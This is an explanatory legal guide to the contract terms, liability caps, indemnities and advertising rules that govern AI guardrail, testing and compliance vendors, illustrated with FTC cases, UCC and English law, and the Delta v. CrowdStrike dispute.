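| AWS, cloud provider's guardrail | None | Fees for the service concerned in the 12 months before the liability arose | Indirect losses; lost profits, revenue, customers and goodwill | Buyer owns the output but may not imply that AWS endorses it | Any outsider's claim about its use, or its users' use, of the service |
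| Mindgard, testing firm | Reasonable commercial efforts, using industry-standard practices | Fees for the 12 months before the month of the claim | Indirect losses; lost business; damage to the buyer's AI systems | No disclosure without consent, with narrow exceptions | Claims from its use of the service, its breach, or its disclosure of results |

Neither guardrail vendor promises that its filter will catch anything. Guardrails AI warrants little beyond its authority to sign the contract. Mindgard promises to follow industry practice, but if a test is bad, the customer's only remedy is to have it repeated. AWS promises more for its consulting than for its software. In its separate service terms, it promises that skilled people will do the consulting work professionally. If they don't, and the customer complains within 90 days, AWS repeats the work or refunds the fee.

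All four caps equal about a year's fees. If Brackwater's guardrail vendor had Guardrails AI's cap and its tester had Mindgard's, Brackwater could recover at most $30,000 from the vendor and $20,000 from the tester. Together that is about 6% of the $840,000 in rebates, and Brackwater would have to win both claims to get it.

The details of a cap can matter as much as the headline figure. AWS counts only the fees for the service that caused the loss, so a company that spends $2 million a year with AWS, including $30,000 on Bedrock, has a cap of $30,000 if Bedrock causes the loss. Guardrails AI counts fees back from the event that caused the loss, whereas Delve counts back from the claim. If Brackwater paid for a one-off test in January, received a careless report in February and claimed 14 months later, Delve's formula would give a cap of zero, while Guardrails AI's would give the full price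 of the test.

Restrictions on sharing are a bigger problem for assurance products than for most software, because the buyer often wants evidence to show to others. Mindgard owns the results of its tests, and a buyer may not disclose them, even in summary, without Mindgard's written consent. The contract allows disclosure when the law requires it, or under a confidentiality agreement to people who need the results to fix the faults. Under these terms, Brackwater could give its test report to a regulator with the power to demand it, but would need consent to show it to an insurer, a prospective client or a regulator making an informal request. A company that buys a test partly to prove that it took care should get that consent in advance.

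### Indemnities that run from buyer to vendor

A buyer can owe the vendor far more under its indemnity than it could recover from the vendor. Suppose Brackwater's 1,400 customers sue the guardrail vendor directly over the false rebate. Under Guardrails AI's terms, the buyer must cover outsiders' claims that arise from its use of the software's outputs. The vendor could argue that Brackwater used an output by relying on the guardrail's verdict and letting the answer through. If that argument succeeded and the customers won, Brackwater would owe the vendor $840,000 plus legal costs. The liability cap would not limit this amount, because Guardrails AI's contract exempts indemnities from it. If Brackwater sued the vendor for ordinary carelessness, it could recover at most $30,000.

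The customers could still sue the vendor as well as Brackwater, but Brackwater would be no better off, since the vendor could recover the money from Brackwater.

AWS's indemnity is broader and also has no cap. It covers any dispute between the buyer and the buyer's own users, and the buyer must pay AWS's hourly rates for the time its staff spend answering subpoenas in those disputes. Mindgard's indemnity covers claims that arise when a buyer discloses test results. If an investor relied on a leaked report and sued Mindgard, the buyer that leaked it would have to pay. The buyer's liability under the contract has no limit, because Mindgard's cap protects only Mindgard.

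All four vendors indemnify buyers only for intellectual property claims. AWS will defend customers, without a cap, against claims that output from Amazon's own models and certain other AWS services infringes intellectual property, but a customer loses that protection if it interferes with the available safety filters or fails to enable them. For services whose safety settings the customer can change, Microsoft's *Customer Copyright Commitment Required Mitigations* similarly makes protection conditional on the customer having put in place every measure that Microsoft's documentation requires.

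A company that switches on the filters can therefore shift a real loss to its supplier, which most assurance products don't allow. But the protection would not cover Brackwater's rebates. The supplier accepts liability for its model's output on only one legal question, and it owes nothing extra if the filter lets a harmful answer through.

### How common these terms are

Nobody seems to have surveyed a representative sample of AI assurance contracts. ConductAtlas, an automated tracker of online terms, reports liability limits at 252 of the 343 platforms it follows (73%). This suggests that liability limits are common in general, but it is not a reliable rate for assurance vendors, because the sample includes unrelated services such as genetic testing and automated tools can miss or misclassify clauses.

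PromptArmor's *Vendors are Deflecting Liability for Anything 'AI'* collects examples from larger software companies. Docker, which sells tools for software developers, disclaims liability for anything an AI agent does, even if the action was foreseeable, and requires customers to indemnify it against the resulting claims. Splunk, which sells monitoring software, appears to accept liability for defects in its AI features and for its own gross negligence. PromptArmor sells alerts about changes to terms like these, so it has an interest in finding alarming ones, and its examples don't show what the average vendor asks for.

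### Technical limits and the vendor's own carelessness

Some disclaimers describe what a product cannot do, however carefully the vendor works. Sphyr's *Terms of Service & Acceptable Use Policy* is unusually specific about these limits. Sphyr's filter checks information about each request and how dense the data is, because passwords and access keys look different from ordinary text. The policy says that the filter does not analyze meaning, so it cannot stop a harmful or incorrect answer, and that it can miss secrets that leak slowly in small pieces. Brackwater could learn from this that the filter would never have caught the false rebate, and could buy a different product.

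In other disclaimers, the vendor refuses responsibility for its own mistakes. A buyer can often tell the two kinds apart by asking whether the disclaimer would still be true of a vendor that did everything right. Mindgard does not guarantee that it will find every vulnerability, and no honest tester could. But it also excludes liability for errors even where the buyer can prove negligence, and makes the buyer bear all the risk of relying on the results, terms that a perfectly careful tester would need much less.

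A warning that a sample cannot cover every topic fairly describes why Brackwater's test report missed the rebate error, although Brackwater might still argue that a competent tester would have asked about rebates. If instead a bug in the tester's scoring program had counted unanswered questions as acceptable, so that the true score was 80% and not 97%, the warning about sampling would be irrelevant. Brackwater could then claim for the careless scoring unless the contract also excluded liability for negligence or put all reliance on the report at Brackwater's own risk.

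Vendors often combine a warning about what their product cannot do with a refusal of liability when it fails. Delve's compliance disclaimer begins reasonably, since no software can guarantee that a company will follow the law, but it then excludes all liability for the buyer's compliance. SovereignShield, a small guardrail vendor, warns that its filter will not catch every attack. It also excludes liability for indirect losses from a security breach, even if the attack passed through its filter. The exclusion does not distinguish between an attack that no filter could have caught and one that the filter missed because of a programming mistake. SafePrompt's *Terms of Service* is clearer about the result. If a prompt injection (text written to make a model follow an attacker's instructions) gets past its filter, the buyer can recover no more than a year's fees or $100, whichever is greater.

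Restrictions on use are harder to classify. NeuralTrust's *Terms of website* forbids customers from uploading data covered by US health-privacy law or the payment-card security standard, and disclaims liability for that data. This may reflect a limit of the product, or only the vendor's wish to avoid expensive claims. Either way, a hospital or a shop gets no protection for its most sensitive data.

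A vendor can also accept part of the risk of its own carelessness. Guardrails AI caps its liability for ordinary negligence but removes the cap for gross negligence (a serious departure from ordinary care) and deliberate wrongdoing. Mindgard also makes an exception for gross negligence, but only for damage its testing does to the buyer's systems. Its term on relying on the test results has no such exception. On the wording alone, a buyer whose chatbot crashed during a grossly careless test has a better claim than a buyer who launched an unsafe chatbot because of a grossly careless report.

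## Comparing sales claims with the small print

The vendors promise little about performance in their contracts, but they often promise much more in their advertising, which most buyers see first. A buyer that signs a disclaimer may lose its claim over the difference, but a regulator can still act against the advertising.

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has brought the most useful cases, against sellers of an AI-text detector, a website compliance tool and an AI weapons scanner. Customers bought these products, much as they buy AI assurance products, to find out or show that something is genuine, lawful or safe. None of the cases below involved a guardrail or an AI audit.

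### The FTC's test for deception

The FTC (1983) set out its test in a policy statement that it still uses. An advertisement is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably in the circumstances about something material, meaning something likely to affect their choices. The FTC does not have to show that the advertisement misled anyone.

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) judges the overall impression an advertisement gives, rather than each sentence on its own. If reasonable readers could take a claim in two ways and one of them is false, the seller is liable for the false one. Suppose a guardrail vendor advertises "complete protection against prompt injection". If reasonable buyers thought this meant that no attack would get through, the vendor could not escape liability by explaining that it meant complete coverage of the attack types it knew about.

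The FTC can usually establish materiality for products like these, because it presumes that express claims and claims about safety or how well a product works are material. Vendors have more room to argue about who the reasonable reader is. When a seller targets a particular group, the FTC asks how a reasonable member of that group would understand the claim. For example, it interprets an advertisement aimed at doctors in light of what doctors know. A vendor could argue that security engineers know no filter catches everything. That argument is weaker if the vendor is writing for boards and procurement teams, as Fin does when it recommends the AIUC-1 certificate.

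The FTC generally ignores puffery, which is exaggeration that ordinary customers don't take seriously. But it rejected that defence from a company that had called a television antenna an "electronic miracle", because the grossly exaggerated claims around the phrase made buyers more likely to believe it. The FTC is also slower to act over cheap products that people buy often and can easily judge, since a dishonest seller would soon lose its customers. That reasoning doesn't apply to a $30,000 AI guardrail, which is neither cheap nor easy to judge.

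### Evidence before the claim

A claim can break the law even if nobody proves it false. In a joint statement in 2000, the FTC and the FCC, the US communications regulator, said that advertisers must be able to substantiate every objective claim, express or implied, that reasonable consumers would find in an advertisement. They need the evidence when they make the claim. A vendor that advertises a 95% catch rate and runs its first test after a customer complains has broken this rule, even if the test confirms the figure.

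Workado advertised its AI-text detector as 98.3% accurate. According to the complaint in the FTC's *In the Matter of Workado, LLC*, the company had neither built the underlying model nor tested it on the marketing copy and other plain writing that its customers mostly submitted. Students in Norway had made the model for an undergraduate thesis on machine-written academic text, and 98.3% was their result for academic text. On non-academic text, their best accuracy was 74.5%, and the model recognised only 53.2% of the machine-written passages.

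Even the 74.5% figure overstates how well the product detects machine-written text, which is what customers pay for. If both figures came from one test with equal numbers of human and machine texts, the model must have recognised about 96% of the human ones, and more than nine-tenths of its errors were machine-written passages that it classified as human.

Under the settlement, Workado may advertise how well its detectors work only if it has competent and reliable evidence at the time. It must also email eligible customers about the case. The FTC's *Workado, LLC, f/k/a Content at Scale AI* (2025) summarises the proposed order, which also required the company to post a description of its evidence within a day of making a claim. The summary lists no payment. The FTC approved the final order 3–0.

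The FTC's orders typically define adequate evidence as tests or other work that qualified people have done objectively, using methods that their profession accepts as accurate. It is unclear what would meet this standard for a guardrail, because AI testing has few accepted methods. The law firm Crowell & Moring, in *FTC Cracks Down on AI Model's AI Detection Claims* (2025), expected the standard to require information about how a company trained and tested its model. At a minimum, the test should resemble the advertised use, which Workado's test did not.

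### Why fine print rarely cures a false headline

accessiBe's product is the closest of these to an AI compliance platform. For $490 a year, the company advertised, its software would bring a website into line with the main international standard for accessibility to disabled people within 48 hours, then rescan it every day to keep it compliant. The complaint in the FTC's *In the Matter of accessiBe Inc. and accessiBe Ltd* describes sites where this did not happen. Some trapped keyboard users in a search box. In one instance the description that blind visitors heard for a picture of filet mignon was "gluten-free item". accessiBe's own testers had found errors on nearly every site they tested by hand.

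AccessiBe had disclosed some limits. For example, its software did not fix PDFs, audio or video unless the customer bought extra services. But the FTC alleged that the company had buried these limits in its terms of service, blog posts and minor web pages, well away from the claim that the software could make any website compliant.

According to the FTC's 1983 statement, accurate small print may not correct a misleading headline, because reasonable people may read only the headline. The statement adds that if a false claim first attracts the buyer, the seller may have broken the law even if the buyer learns the truth before paying. A vendor that advertises complete protection therefore takes a risk if it relies on a "no guarantee" clause that customers see only when they sign.

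The FTC issued its order against accessiBe in April 2025. The company must pay $1 million and may not claim without evidence that its software makes websites compliant. If it advertises an endorsement from someone it has paid, it must disclose the payment very near the endorsement, and a disclosure in a hyperlink or pop-up isn't near enough. The order binds only accessiBe, but FTC staff advise advertisers in general that consumers should not have to hunt for a disclosure.

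A qualification can help readers if it changes what they understand before they decide. Sphyr's warning that its filter does not analyse meaning is the right kind of qualification, and it would be most useful next to the main sales claim.

### Independent tests and false seals

Evolv sells AI weapons scanners to schools, stadiums and hospitals. The FTC alleged that the company falsely advertised the scanners as able to detect all weapons and ignore harmless belongings. In 2022 a scanner reportedly missed a seven-inch knife, which someone then used to stab a student. After school officials raised the sensitivity, the false-alarm rate reached 50%. In an earlier stadium test, according to Sports Litigation Alert's *FTC Settlement with Stadium Security Company Evolv Technologies*, the scanners missed two small handguns and caught knives only 58% of the time.

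Evolv had also advertised a test by "a trusted, fully independent third party". *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (Ferguson, 2024) summarises the FTC's allegations that Evolv helped design the test, worked with the testers to remove negative findings from their report, and sponsored lunches at their conferences, but disclosed none of this. The company settled without admitting or denying the allegations. In a statement quoted by NBC Chicago, it said the case was about past marketing materials.

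Many AI testing jobs have some of these features, because the client usually helps choose the test's scope and may decide what to publish. This is not unlawful in itself, but advertising the result as fully independent without disclosing the client's role creates legal risk.

The FTC had dealt with misleading seals long before AI products. ControlScan sold websites privacy and security seals to display. In 2010 the FTC alleged that ControlScan had done little or nothing to verify some of the sites, and that its seals showed the current date although it did not review the sites daily. The settlement included a $750,000 judgment, suspended because ControlScan could not pay, and its founder gave up $102,000. TRUSTe certified websites' privacy practices and told the public that it rechecked each certified company every year. In 2014 the FTC alleged that TRUSTe had skipped more than 1,000 of these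 checks, and the company paid $200,000.

In both cases the FTC was protecting web users who had no contract with the certifier. The false statements were about the certifier's checks, so the FTC did not need to show that any certified site had leaked users' data. An AI certifier that does the work it describes but reaches the wrong conclusion is therefore much less exposed to FTC action than one that skips the work.

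### FTC policy in 2026

*A Look at the FTC's Current Approach to AI Regulation* (DiResta, 2026) reports that the FTC has become more lenient towards AI tools themselves but not towards false claims about them. In December 2025 the FTC cancelled an earlier order against Rytr, whose AI writing tool could produce fake reviews. The complaint had not alleged that Rytr knew, or had reason to know, that its customers would use the tool to deceive people. *"Operation AI Comply" 2 Years Later* (Fleischaker, 2026) reports that the FTC opened more than a dozen cases over exaggerated AI claims in 2025. Many of the recent cases concern claims made to businesses, and the FTC applies the same rules on deception and evidence to those claims.

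Fleischaker also notes that the FTC has again begun to charge companies that supply others with deceptive marketing material. This could affect vendors that issue badges. If a testing firm gave Brackwater a "certified safe" badge based on 400 questions, knowing that Brackwater would show it to customers, the firm might be liable for the impression the badge created.

In July 2026 the FTC published a draft policy, the *Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems*. It mainly targets companies that secretly steer an AI system's answers away from what users would expect. DiResta explains that, under the draft, a wrong answer is not necessarily deceptive, but a company could be deceiving customers if it misstates how likely wrong answers are. A company also cannot rely on a disclosure buried in its terms of service.

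The FTC does not appear to have acted in 2026 against a seller of AI safety, security or compliance products. In the nearest case, the FTC (2026) finalised orders in August requiring Cox Media Group and two smaller firms to pay $930,000 in total. They had sold a service that supposedly used AI to target advertisements based on conversations near people's phones and other devices. According to the FTC, the service did not listen to conversations, and customers instead got email lists at a large markup.

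### Misleading advertising to businesses in the UK and the EU

The UK and the EU also prohibit advertising that misleads businesses, but a misled business gets less help than a misled consumer. In the UK, the Business Protection from Misleading Marketing Regulations 2008 make it an offence to advertise in a way that deceives traders and is likely to affect their economic behaviour, but they give deceived traders no right to compensation. The Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 lets the Competition and Markets Authority fine a company that misleads consumers up to 10% of its worldwide turnover without going to court.

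Two EU directives cover misleading sales claims, one protecting traders and the other consumers. The traders' directive, from 2006, lets courts and authorities require an advertiser to produce evidence for its factual claims. Since 2022, the consumer directive has also entitled consumers to remedies such as compensation or a price reduction, which the traders' directive does not provide.

EU law defines advertising broadly. In 2013 the EU's Court of Justice ruled on a dispute between two Belgian makers of sorting machines, one of which had used the other's name in a web address and in hidden keywords on its site. The court held that both uses could be advertising. A vendor's product page would clearly qualify.

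### Matching each claim to a promise, a test or nothing

A buyer can apply the regulators' approach before it signs, and the work takes perhaps an afternoon.

1. Save a dated copy of the product page, and list every statement that would influence the purchase, including badges and headlines.
2. Write down what a reasonable buyer would take each statement to mean. Cross out obvious puffery.
3. Look for the same promise in the contract, and note any disclaimer that contradicts it.
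4. If the contract contains no such promise, ask for the test behind the statement. Check who ran it and when, on which version, with what kind of input, and whether it measured what the statement describes.
5. Mark whatever remains as "nothing". Ask the vendor to add it to the contract or supply a test.

In 2025, AWS advertised "mathematically rigorous guarantees" for one check in Bedrock Guardrails. The contract doesn't support this claim, because AWS's customer agreement disclaims all warranties. The technology supports it in part. The check translates a chatbot's answer into formal logic and compares it with rules drawn from the buyer's documents. A proof can establish that the translated answer follows from the rules, but not that the translation is accurate or that the rules are up to date. If Brackwater had left its old rebate in the rules, the check could have approved the false offer.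 Because the translation can also be wrong, Brackwater should ask AWS how often that happens on answers like its own.

Workado's page, as the FTC captured it on 3 October 2023, shows what the fourth step can uncover.

| Statement on the page | What the evidence was | Match |
|---|---|---|
| The detector is 98.3% accurate | The students' test on academic text | A test result, but for the wrong kind of text |
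| It detects text from ChatGPT, GPT-4, Claude and Bard | The students trained the model only on ChatGPT's text, and Workado did not test the others | Nothing |
| Its training material included blog posts and Wikipedia entries | The students used research abstracts | Nothing, and the evidence contradicts it |
| It is "one of the most trusted" | No measure of trust | Probably puffery |

The students had published their results online, so a buyer who learned which model Workado used could have completed the table without the FTC's help. A vendor with good reasons to keep a test confidential can usually still show the results to a serious buyer under a confidentiality agreement. If it refuses, the buyer should disregard the claim.

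### What a business buyer gets from an FTC order

Business buyers seldom recover much when the FTC wins. In 2021 the Supreme Court held that the FTC can get orders about future conduct, but not refunds, through its usual route in the federal courts. Another part of the FTC Act allows refunds under stricter conditions.

The FTC's *Motion to Approve Proposed Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (2024) contains the terms Evolv accepted. Some schools could cancel the rest of their contracts, but they got no money back and still owed any fees already due. The order excluded, among others, schools that had first tried the scanners for at least 30 days or had bought 15 or more. Ferguson, who now chairs the FTC, thought even this right to cancel put the agency at "the very edge of its authority", and another commissioner, Holyoak (2024), opposed it.

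Suppose Brackwater had signed a three-year contract for its $30,000-a-year guardrail, and the FTC obtained a similar order against the vendor halfway through. Brackwater could avoid the remaining $45,000 in fees, but it would not recover the $45,000 it had already paid or any of the $840,000 in rebates.

Even when a company pays, its customers may get little. accessiBe's home page claimed 167,743 customers. If that number was right and the whole $1 million went to refunds, each customer would get about $6. The FTC accused Air AI of misleading small businesses about earnings and refunds. Air AI agreed to an $18 million judgment in March 2026, but CFO Dive reported that the company and its owners could not afford that and would pay $50,000.

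Buyers can't sue under the FTC Act themselves. They need their own claim, such as fraud or misrepresentation, and the vendor will probably answer with the entire-agreement clause. An FTC settlement doesn't prove their case. accessiBe neither admitted nor denied the allegations, and under its order they are taken as true only in later FTC proceedings to collect the money. The settlement therefore does little for accessiBe's customers, scores of whom have faced lawsuits over inaccessible websites, according to the law firm Fredrikson. They do at least have the FTC's allegation that accessiBe's own testers had found the errors.

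## Judging whether a disclaimer will hold against the buyer

When one business sues another, courts usually enforce the disclaimers and liability cap in their contract. The exceptions mostly concern dishonesty and extreme carelessness. A lawyer looking for an exception would check, in order, whether the buyer agreed to the term, whether its wording covers the loss, whether a legal rule forbids it, and whether the buyer has a claim that doesn't depend on the contract.

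The rules on whether a disclaimer holds against the buyer vary between American states, and English law differs from all of them. The governing-law clause, usually near the end of the contract, can therefore matter as much as the liability cap.

### Agreement and wording

A company that signs a contract must normally keep to its terms, even those it didn't read. For online terms, American courts ask whether the buyer had reasonable notice of them and did something to show agreement, such as ticking a box. Business buyers rarely win by arguing that they never agreed, because someone in procurement has usually signed an order form that incorporates the vendor's terms.

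A buyer has a better chance of defeating a disclaimer or liability cap if the vendor changed the terms after the buyer signed. Suppose Brackwater signed in January, when its guardrail vendor's website set the cap at three years' fees, or $90,000, and the vendor reduced it in June to one year's fees, or $30,000. Which cap applies would depend on whether the contract allowed such changes and whether Brackwater had notice of this one.

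Courts tend to read an unclear exclusion against the party relying on it, and many want clear words before they let a company escape liability for its own negligence. Delve's narrowly worded cap might therefore not cover a negligence claim. A better-drafted cap applies to any claim related to the contract, whatever its legal form.

The exclusion of indirect losses is harder to apply. Brackwater would argue that the $840,000 in rebates is a direct loss, since buyers install guardrails to stop wrong answers and Brackwater owes the rebates because of one. The vendor would reply that the loss came from Brackwater's particular offer to its customers. Brackwater probably has the better argument, but even if it won, the cap would still limit what it could recover.

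### The Uniform Commercial Code

Article 2 of the Uniform Commercial Code (UCC), a model law that American states have adopted with variations, governs sales of goods. Under section 2-316, a seller that wants to exclude the implied promise of merchantability must mention merchantability, and a written exclusion must be conspicuous, which is why vendors print these clauses in capitals. Selling something "as is" usually removes all the implied promises.

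Express promises are harder to disclaim. If a contract states that a guardrail catches 95% of the attacks in a named test, and another clause disclaims all warranties, a court will try to reconcile the two. If it can't reasonably do so, the promise prevails, which is a good reason to get a performance figure into the contract. A figure that appears only in a sales presentation may not count, because a party generally cannot use earlier statements to contradict a written contract that both sides meant to be complete.

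Section 2-719 governs limits on remedies. The parties may agree that the buyer's only remedy is repair or a refund, but if that remedy fails "of its essential purpose", the buyer regains the UCC's ordinary remedies. This could help a Delve customer if Delve chose to repair its software but had not succeeded after months of trying. The parties may also exclude consequential damages unless the exclusion is unconscionable, which roughly means too one-sided for a court to enforce. The law firm Watt Tieder describes the same two limits in Georgia's version of the section. Courts presume that excluding damages for personal injury from consumer goods is unconscionable, but they make no such presumption for commercial losses.

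A buyer can defeat a clause that limits it to repairs and still be unable to recover most of its losses, because the contract also excludes consequential damages. In *Chatlos Systems v. National Cash Register* (1980), a federal appeals court found that NCR's promise to repair a business computer system had failed of its essential purpose, but it still enforced the exclusion of consequential damages. The buyer could recover the difference in value between the system it got and the one NCR had promised, but not its wider business losses. Some other courts have refused to enforce the exclusion once the repair remedy failed.

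It is also doubtful whether Article 2 applies to most AI assurance products. Courts have often treated software on a disk as goods. A subscriber to an online guardrail only gets access to software on someone else's computers. Many courts regard that as a service, although some apply the UCC's rules by analogy. When a contract mixes goods and services, courts commonly ask which predominates. A test report from a firm like AIDX is almost certainly a service.

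If Article 2 doesn't apply, the buyer loses the article's implied promises and its essential-purpose rule. Losing the implied promises matters little in practice, since nearly every vendor disclaims them. A court can still refuse to enforce an unconscionable term under general contract law, but a company will seldom persuade it that a liability cap in a commercial contract is unconscionable.

### Fraud, wilful harm and gross negligence

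Section 1668 of California's Civil Code forbids contracts that exempt anyone, directly or indirectly, from responsibility for their own fraud, for wilful injury to another's person or property, or for breaking the law. Until 2025, it was unclear whether this applied to clauses that only limit damages.

A dispute over barbecue sauce settled the question for wilful injury. New England Country Foods supplied the sauce to the grocery chain Trader Joe's and hired VanLaw to manufacture it. New England alleged that VanLaw had secretly promised Trader Joe's a copy, which ended New England's business with the chain. It sought $6 million in lost profits and punitive damages. The contract excluded lost profits and capped other damages at two years' revenue from the products, so a federal court dismissed the claim.

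In response to a question from the federal appeals court, California's Supreme Court unanimously held in *New England Country Foods, LLC v. VanLaw Food Products, Inc.* (Liu, 2025) that section 1668 also invalidates limits on damages for wilful injury. Otherwise, parties could agree a price in advance for deliberately harming each other. The rule applies even when two companies have negotiated the clause. The court assumed the allegations were true and did not decide whether VanLaw had committed any wrong apart from breaking the contract.

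Liu explained that companies may still limit their liability for a pure breach of contract, even a deliberate one, whatever the motive. If a vendor promised monthly retests and skipped them to save money, its liability cap would still apply unless it had also broken a duty that exists apart from the contract, such as by lying about the tests.

Whether a disclaimer of negligence holds depends partly on how careless the company was. California lets companies disclaim ordinary negligence unless the contract affects the public interest, which courts judge by factors such as whether the service is essential and how much bargaining power the customer had. In *City of Santa Barbara v. Superior Court* (2007), the state's Supreme Court held that a release from liability for gross negligence is generally unenforceable. That case concerned a full release, and the sauce case concerned wilful injury,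 so neither directly decides whether a cap on liability is enforceable in cases of gross negligence. Liu's review of earlier decisions suggests that courts would treat caps and full releases alike.

Several of the out-of-state decisions in that review involve alarm companies. Like guardrails, burglar and fire alarms are meant to catch rare events, and their sellers often limit liability to a small sum. Courts in Nebraska, Colorado and Georgia refused to let such limits protect an alarm company whose conduct was bad enough. In the 1988 Georgia case, the court held that a limit on liability for negligence doesn't cover "wilful and wanton" conduct.

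Gross negligence is easier to plead than to prove. In California it means a lack of even scant care, or an extreme departure from what a careful person would do. New York courts look for conduct close to intentional wrongdoing. A guardrail vendor that tests each release but misses a bug is probably careless at most.

### The economic loss rule

To defeat the cap by proving fraud or gross negligence, a buyer still needs a claim to which those rules apply. In many American states, the economic loss rule stops a party to a contract from suing in tort (the law of civil wrongs outside contract, including negligence) for financial loss caused only by a broken promise. Without this rule, a buyer could avoid most caps by describing a careless breach as negligence. The main exceptions are for injury to people, damage to other property, and breach of a duty that exists independently of the contract.

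A 2012 California case, *Food Safety Net Services v. Eco Safe Systems*, resembles a dispute over an AI test report. A laboratory had agreed to study Eco Safe's food disinfection equipment under a contract that excluded liability for lost profits and consequential damages. The court upheld the exclusion against Eco Safe's claims for breach of contract and negligence. It accepted that the exclusion could not block a fraud claim, but rejected Eco Safe's fraud claim because the company had not shown any wrong beyond the breach of contract.

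If a tester writes "we ran 400 questions" but ran only 40, the client should be able to plead fraud. If the tester ran all 400 carelessly, the client probably has only a contract claim, subject to the contract's liability cap.

The buyers did better in the older tomato-seed case, *Klein v. Asgrow Seed Co.* (1966). The company sold seed as an early-maturing variety, knowing that late-maturing seed was mixed in, and the growers lost half a field. The contract limited damages to the price of the seed. The court held that this limit did not cover a knowing misdescription. It also held that a limit that did cover one would have been void under section 1668, partly because state law prohibited selling falsely labelled seed. A vendor whose accuracy figure broke a false-advertising law might face the same argument.

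### The reasonableness test in England

English law has no separate rule for gross negligence. Under the Unfair Contract Terms Act 1977, a vendor can never exclude liability for death or personal injury caused by its negligence. It can limit liability for other losses caused by its negligence only if the term is reasonable, and the same test applies to liability for breach of contract when the buyer deals on the vendor's standard written terms. The vendor must prove that the term is reasonable.

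A court judges whether a disclaimer was reasonable as of the date of the contract, so the vendor's later conduct is irrelevant. It considers the parties' bargaining strength, whether the buyer knew of the term, and whether the buyer could have bought from another vendor without a similar term. If the term caps liability at a fixed sum, under the Act the court must also consider the vendor's resources and whether the vendor could have insured against the liability.

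Software cases have come out differently under this test. In *St Albans City and District Council v. International Computers Ltd* (1996), an error in the supplier's software overstated the local population, so the council set a local tax too low and lost about £1.3 million. The contract capped damages at £100,000, but the supplier had £50 million of insurance. The courts found the cap unreasonable.

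In *Watford Electronics v. Sanderson* (2001), a computer retailer claimed about £5.5 million over a business system that had cost it roughly £105,000. The contract excluded indirect losses and limited other damages to the price. The trial judge found these terms unreasonable, but the Court of Appeal disagreed because the parties were experienced, had similar bargaining power and had negotiated the deal. The judges thought such companies should generally decide for themselves what is fair.

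Most buyers of AI assurance products would be closer to the buyer in Watford, but a small company that must accept a large vendor's terms unchanged has a reasonable argument against a liability cap. The argument is stronger if every competing vendor has a similar cap, because the buyer has no real alternative. A court might still uphold a cap of one year's fees for a start-up vendor that could not get insurance and reject the same cap for AWS.

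No vendor can exclude liability for its own fraud in persuading a buyer to sign. Terms that exclude liability for innocent or careless misrepresentation must also be reasonable. But if the parties choose English law for a contract that would otherwise fall under the law of a country outside the UK, the Act's main controls don't apply. A German buyer could therefore lose this protection by agreeing with an American vendor to use English law as a neutral option.

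### Delta v. CrowdStrike

The largest current dispute over these rules concerns CrowdStrike's Falcon, security software that runs deep inside customers' computers and monitors them for attacks. On 19 July 2024, CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed more than 8 million Windows machines worldwide. At Delta Air Lines, it crashed about 37,000 computers and disrupted the travel plans of 1.3 million customers, according to TechTarget. Delta cancelled about 7,000 flights over five days and put its direct losses at more than $500 million.

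Delta sued CrowdStrike in a Georgia state court in October 2024. In its complaint, Delta (2024) alleged that CrowdStrike had skipped basic tests and sent the update to everyone at once instead of in stages. Delta quoted CrowdStrike's president, Michael Sentonas, who said at a hacking conference that the company had done things "horribly wrong". Delta's claims included breach of contract, gross negligence, fraud, computer trespass and product liability.

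CrowdStrike blamed much of the loss on Delta, which had recovered more slowly from the update than American and United. In an August 2024 letter, CrowdStrike (2024) demanded that Delta keep its records on IT system design and upgrade decisions. On the day Delta sued, CrowdStrike filed its own case in federal court. According to the law firm FMG Law, CrowdStrike asked the court to declare that the contract limited its liability and that it had not committed gross negligence or wilful misconduct.

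Delta and CrowdStrike signed the contract in June 2022. It limits liability and excludes consequential damages. CrowdStrike's lawyer, Michael Carlinsky, told CRN that any surviving claims would be "contractually capped in the single-digit-millions of dollars" (*5 Things To Watch In Delta’s Lawsuit Against CrowdStrike*). If he is right, Delta could recover less than 2% of what it says it lost.

On 16 May 2025 Judge Kelly Lee Ellerbe allowed part of the case to continue. She let the gross negligence claim proceed because Delta had alleged that testing the update on a single computer would have revealed the error, according to The Star's *Delta can sue CrowdStrike over computer outage that caused 7,000 canceled flights* (2025). She also allowed the computer trespass claim because Delta said it had opted out of automatic updates. If it had, CrowdStrike may have entered Delta's computers without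 permission.

CRN reported that Ellerbe dismissed the fraud claim, but The Star reported that she let a narrower version proceed, about a promise not to put an "unauthorized back door" into Delta's computers. The two reports are probably compatible, since Ellerbe rejected the allegations about statements made before the June 2022 contract. Delta had already withdrawn its product liability claim and its claim under Georgia's consumer protection statute.

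Ellerbe was not persuaded by Delta's general attack on the economic loss rule. Transportation Today's *Georgia judge dismantles most of Delta’s $500M lawsuit against CrowdStrike* quotes her describing both companies as "successful, sophisticated business entities" that could have agreed to set the rule aside. The surviving tort claims therefore need a duty beyond the contract. Statute provides that duty for computer trespass, but its source is less obvious for gross negligence. CrowdStrike had argued in its motion to dismiss, quoted by NBC Philadelphia, that the rule bars Delta from recovering its economic losses in tort.

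The ruling supports buyers less than some headlines suggested. At this stage, a Georgia judge takes the allegations as true and may dismiss a claim only if it could not succeed on any evidence. Ellerbe does not appear to have decided whether the cap applies to the claims she allowed to proceed.

The missing test helps Delta's case, but CrowdStrike's own review of the outage found that an automated checker had examined the update and passed it because of a bug in the checker. Georgia defines gross negligence as the absence of even slight care, so CrowdStrike can argue that running a faulty check still counts as some care. Delta would reply that a company updating millions of machines at once should have tried the update on at least one real computer first.

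CrowdStrike said in the *Commitments and Contingencies* section of its financial filings, current in mid-2026, that the case had moved to Atlanta's business court and that the two sides were still exchanging evidence. The court appears not to have ruled on liability or the cap by early December 2026.

### The passengers' claims against CrowdStrike

Stranded passengers also sued CrowdStrike, in federal court in Texas. They had not signed its contract with Delta or any other airline, so the cap did not bind them. They claimed negligence and public nuisance, and sought costs including hotels, meals, replacement flights and lost work.

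In *Del Rio v. CrowdStrike* (2025), CrowdStrike relied on the Airline Deregulation Act, a federal law that stops states from enforcing their own rules on airlines' prices, routes and services. The Act covers ordinary negligence claims as well as state statutes. The US District Court for the Western District of Texas dismissed the case. It reasoned that the Act would have blocked the same claims against the airlines, because the claims concerned services such as ticketing and rebooking. The court held that the Act also blocked them against CrowdStrike, even though the company serves many other industries.

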